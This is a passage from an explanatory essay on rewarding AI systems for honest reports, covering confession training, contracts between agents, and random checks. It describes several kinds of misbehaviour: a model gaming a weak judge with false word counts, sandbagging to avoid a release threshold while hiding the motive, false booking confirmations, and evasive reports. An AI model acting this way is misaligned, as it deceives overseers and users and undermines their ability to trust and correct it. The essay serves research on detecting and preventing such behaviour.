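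The trainers kept this score separate from the reward for the main answer, so an admission could not change that reward. Suppose, for example, that the agent cheats on a task and earns 1. An accepted confession earns another 0.5, and the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials.

| After cheating, the agent | Separate rewards | An admission cancels the task reward |
|---|---|---|
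| admits it | 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 |
| denies it | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

When the task and the confession are rewarded separately, the agent gets more reward by admitting that it cheated, even though the judge believes half of all false denials. If the trainer takes back the task reward after an admission, the agent gets much more reward by denying it. If the confession's reward also reinforced the main answer, an agent might learn to break rules that are easy to confess to.

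Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. This figure seems to be a share of all attempts, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. According to OpenAI, most of the unconfessed violations came from confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

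One test used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. Yet the model also became more likely to confess when it failed the task, and by the end it did so nearly every time. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge who can't find a fault alone can often verify one that the model points out, which makes an honest confession the easiest way to earn the reward.

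Their follow-up used a somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that the behaviour had caused it to miss an objective, rather than that it was unsure. The results were worse on a test that gives models a reason to do badly on purpose, because scoring above a threshold would stop their developer from releasing them. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive is what an evaluator would most want to know. They also warn that a model may answer the questions on the form honestly and not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

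Models can also learn to confess from examples, without a reward. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes. When questioned, the models then revealed hidden goals they had been given, even when instructed to keep them secret. The researchers had written these goals into the prompt, so the models could repeat them. A model that learned to exaggerate through reward may have no such statement to repeat.

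Confession training usually changes the same weights that produce the main answers, so it could alter those answers even if the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The adapter is switched off while the model does its main task, so training it can't change how the model does that task.

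### Giving the agent a share of the reader's result

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) studied learning agents that want different things but can use a contract to change that. One agent, the sender, has information, and the other, the receiver, has to act. If the receiver accepts the contract, it gives the sender a fixed share of its reward in return for advice.

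One of their examples is a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 point for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for any hire. If the professor writes honest letters, each of them averages 1/3 of a point per student. But the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then strong with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the recruiter to hire, so the professor averages 2/3 of a point and the recruiter averages 0.

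The learning agents came close to this. The professor often settled on recommending all strong students and 45% of the weak ones. At other times it recommended only weak students, and the recruiter could learn to hire the students without a recommendation. Contracts that gave the professor a share *c* of the recruiter's reward changed little. Under such a contract, honesty earns the professor 1/3 + *c*/3, which reaches 2/3 only when *c* is 1 and the recruiter keeps nothing.

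Contracts had more effect in a second experiment, in which the receiver moved around a grid collecting apples and diamonds but valued only the apples. The table shows average rewards when the sender valued both equally.

| Share of the grid the receiver sees | Receiver alone | With free advice: receiver, sender | With contracts: receiver, sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | −20.8 | 33.2, 49.5 | 5.5, 69.3 |
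| About 50% | 11.7 | 46.6, 32.2 | 20.8, 56.7 |

With contracts, the receiver with the narrow view got better advice and collected more apples and about half as many diamonds. But the sender charged so much for the advice that the receiver ended up far worse off than with the free, biased advice. The two together earned no more than before. When their aims were opposed, contracts didn't help, because the receiver learned that the advice was worthless.

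Without contracts, the receiver did better when it could see more. The sender gave more weight to the receiver's interests because a receiver that could see a lot could otherwise ignore the sender. A developer who can run even half of the tests may therefore get better reports about the rest.

The sender's high price matters if a company charges for its assistant by results. It matters less in training, where reward is only a number, so a trainer can add the partner's result to the agent's reward without taking anything from the partner. But if the assistant is also still rewarded for being believed, a naive developer's losses from wrong beliefs act like the lying cost in the earlier worked example. Giving those losses more weight reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

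Sreenivas and Larson's sender could find complete honesty worthwhile because it chose only how often to give honest advice and could not exaggerate slightly. It also announced that choice before the receiver acted. Developers have no comparable way to know how often an assistant will put their interests first.

### Where the exaggeration can go

All of these remedies need some source of information that the agent can't influence with its report, and each leaves a different gap.

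| Remedy | What the trainer needs | Where exaggeration can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Score stated probabilities | The true answer to each scored claim | Vague claims, and options nobody tries |
| Wait for consequences | Time, or a simulator that ignores the agent's claims | Harms that appear late or that the user never discovers |
| Penalise false beliefs | The truth and a good model of the reader | Facts missing from the list, and readers who interpret reports differently |
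| Reward confessions separately | A judge that accepts honest admissions more often than false denials | The main report, and faults nobody asks about |
| Share the reader's result | A result that somebody can measure | Reports that don't affect the measured result |

The repair from the theory of RLHF is to model the evaluator's beliefs. This also requires an accurate model of the evaluator, but it is meant to recover the true reward from people's choices instead of adding a penalty.

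Correcting the reward for one claim can shift exaggeration to other claims or leave them unaffected, depending on how the claims are related. If an assistant reports on both tests and code quality, and the trainer scores only the statement about tests, the assistant has as much incentive to praise the code as before. But when the assistant must choose between replies to the same event, lowering the reward for one can make another more common. Suppose that after a failed booking, a false confirmation earns 1, changing the subject earns 0.6, and an admission earns 0.1. If the trainer reduces the reward for false confirmations to −1, changing the subject earns the most, and training makes it more common. This may be what happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out false bookings and the assistant began to discourage trips instead.

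Random checks can reduce the first problem. A trainer could check one of the ten claims in each report and multiply that claim's score by ten, much as the decision-maker with the urns did. On average, this gives the assistant the same reward as checking all ten, although the reward varies more and training may take longer. The trainer would have to draw from a fixed list of questions, such as which files the assistant opened and which tests it ran, because if the trainer drew only from the claims in the report, the assistant could avoid a check by leaving something out.

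To deal with competing replies, the trainer could raise the reward for an admission above that of every evasive reply, including ones nobody has thought of. In the booking example, 0.7 would be enough. But this makes giving up more attractive. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1, trying reduces the reward by 0.2 for the extra time, and the assistant can admit failure without trying. If its best alternative to trying is an evasion that earns 0.6, trying earns more on average only if the chance of success is above one half. If an admission earns 0.7, the chance has to be above two thirds, so the assistant would abandon more hard tasks.

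Separate confessions avoid this trade-off because an accurate confession earns the same reward whether the assistant succeeded or failed. But they don't change the main report, so they protect the developer who reads it only if the developer also sees the confession. If the developer then gives a lower rating because of the confession, and the company trains on that rating, confessing once again reduces the assistant's reward. A company that wants to show confessions to its customers would therefore have to collect their ratings first, or exclude from training any ratings by people who had seen a confession.
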